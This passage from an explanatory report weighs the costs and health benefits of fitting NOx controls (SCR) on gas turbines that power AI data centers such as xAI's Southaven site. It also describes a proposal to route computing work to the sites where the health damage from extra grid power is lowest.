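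This explains why a regulator might not require SCR, but it doesn't show that Mississippi officials made such a calculation. They had classified the turbines as mobile, so they didn't need to consider SCR.

If emission standards applied to the equipment itself, a turbine would have to meet the same NOx limit wherever it operated. The owner would install SCR before the first job, when it is cheapest, and recover the cost from every customer. Mississippi and Tennessee would get equally clean turbines whichever state issued the permit. EPA could do this through the nonroad rule that the White House is reviewing, but only if the limit is low enough to require SCR.

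The main objection to requiring SCR is that it would delay power. When EPA set looser limits for temporary turbines, it cited commenters who argued that SCR was too complex for turbines meant to supply power quickly. At Southaven, however, seven of the first eight turbines had SCR, and all eight arrived within three weeks. That doesn't prove there would be enough SCR units if every developer needed them at once. A rule that applied only to newly built turbines would give manufacturers time to expand production, but it would leave today's rental fleet unchanged.

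EPA also expects medium-sized temporary turbines to run at less than 45% of their capacity over a year, which makes SCR less cost-effective. The 29 turbines also appear to run below 45%, but SCR still passes the 30-year test. The ratio would be higher for turbines that run more, because the purchase price stays the same.

### How sturdy is the result?

| Assumption changed | Ratio over 30 years, all states |
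|---|---|
| None | 1.49 to 1.62 |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.11 to 2.37 |
| Ammonia slip of 1.4 ppm | 1.34 to 1.47 |
| Ammonia slip of 2.8 ppm | 1.20 to 1.31 |
| Benefits from less ozone included | 1.81 to 1.98 |
| Newer study of PM2.5 and deaths | 2.89 to 3.16 |
| AP4 model, exhaust released near the ground | 2.05 to 2.24 |
| EASIUR model | 0.52 to 0.56 |

The discount rate matters because the owner pays for SCR now and people benefit for decades. A death avoided in 20 years counts for about a quarter as much as one avoided today at a 7% rate, and more than half as much at 3%. Many economists would consider 7% too high for a decision about public health, so the main estimate, which uses 7%, is cautious in this respect.

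Ammonia slip would have to reach 4.7 to 5.6 parts per million (ppm) to cancel the net benefit. The permit for xAI's permanent plant allows the equivalent of 1.4 or 2.8 ppm, depending on the turbine. A badly run system could exceed that, which is a good reason to monitor ammonia as well as NOx.

The main estimate also leaves out the direct effects of NO2, such as childhood asthma, which would raise it. SCR doesn't remove the particles that turbines emit directly, so leaving them out makes little difference. If the turbines emit twice as much NOx as the inventory lists, as another satellite study suggests, the ratio would be close to 3.

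The case for SCR depends more on the air quality model than on any other assumption in the table. EASIUR predicts about a third as many deaths as the main model from the same NOx, so SCR would cost nearly twice what it saves. The benefit-cost ratio stays below 1 even with a 3% discount rate. EASIUR is probably less reliable for a source on the edge of Memphis, because its cells are 36 km wide, while the main model's are about 1 km wide in cities.

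The case for SCR also depends on location. Its benefit-cost ratio would be 0.95 to 1.04 if the same emissions came from the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and 0.82 to 0.90 if they came from a planned power complex near Amarillo. At a 3% discount rate, the benefits would exceed the costs at both sites. A national standard would therefore require SCR at some remote sites where the benefits barely exceed the costs or fall short of them. That is less of a drawback for mobile turbines, since nobody knows in advance which cities they will end up near.

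EPA's economic analysis of its 2026 turbine standards didn't put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing NOx. By EPA's costing method, SCR on these turbines costs about $13,100 to $14,300 per metric ton of NOx removed over 30 years, but each ton removed avoids about $21,000 of health damage in the main model, after allowing for the delay.

### Moving the computing instead

A company with data centers in several regions can also reduce harm by choosing where to run its work. Some AI training can pause for a while or move to another site. Han and colleagues propose "health-informed computing", which assigns each site a health price, meaning the estimated health damage from one more unit of grid electricity at that place and time. Software then sends work to the sites where this total is lowest:

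(electricity price + health price + carbon price × carbon emitted per unit) × electricity used

Suppose power costs $60 per megawatt-hour at one site and $65 at another, but the health damage per megawatt-hour is $40 at the first and $15 at the second. Ignoring carbon, the combined cost is $20 lower at the second site.

The researchers tested the idea on one technology company's 13 US data center locations, based on its electricity use in 2023 and health prices that change every five minutes. They assumed each site could use up to 1.5 times its normal electricity.

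| What the software minimizes | Health cost | Electricity cost | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (actual use in 2023) | $393 million | $756 million | 6.60 million tons |
| Health cost only | −26% | −2% | −1% |
| Health and electricity costs | −26% | −3% | −1% |
| Carbon emissions only | +3% | +1% | −7% |

Harm to health rose slightly when computing work was shifted between data centers to cut carbon emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a power plant emits it, but a ton of NOx or sulfur dioxide does more damage when emitted upwind of a big city. Companies that already move work to cut carbon could therefore be making air pollution worse without noticing.

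The 26% reduction is probably close to the best case. In the test, the software could move any work to any site with room, but a real company has to keep some services close to their users and some data in place. Reserving room for 50% more work at every site would also be very expensive, and the electricity savings in the table don't include that cost. Moving large amounts of work between sites could also change which power stations respond to demand, and therefore the health prices.

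The health prices include only deaths and rely on a simplified air quality model. Some people would also breathe more pollution so that others could breathe less, and the two groups would rarely live near each other. The test covers only grid power, so a company with its own gas turbines would have to calculate a separate health price for each turbine site.
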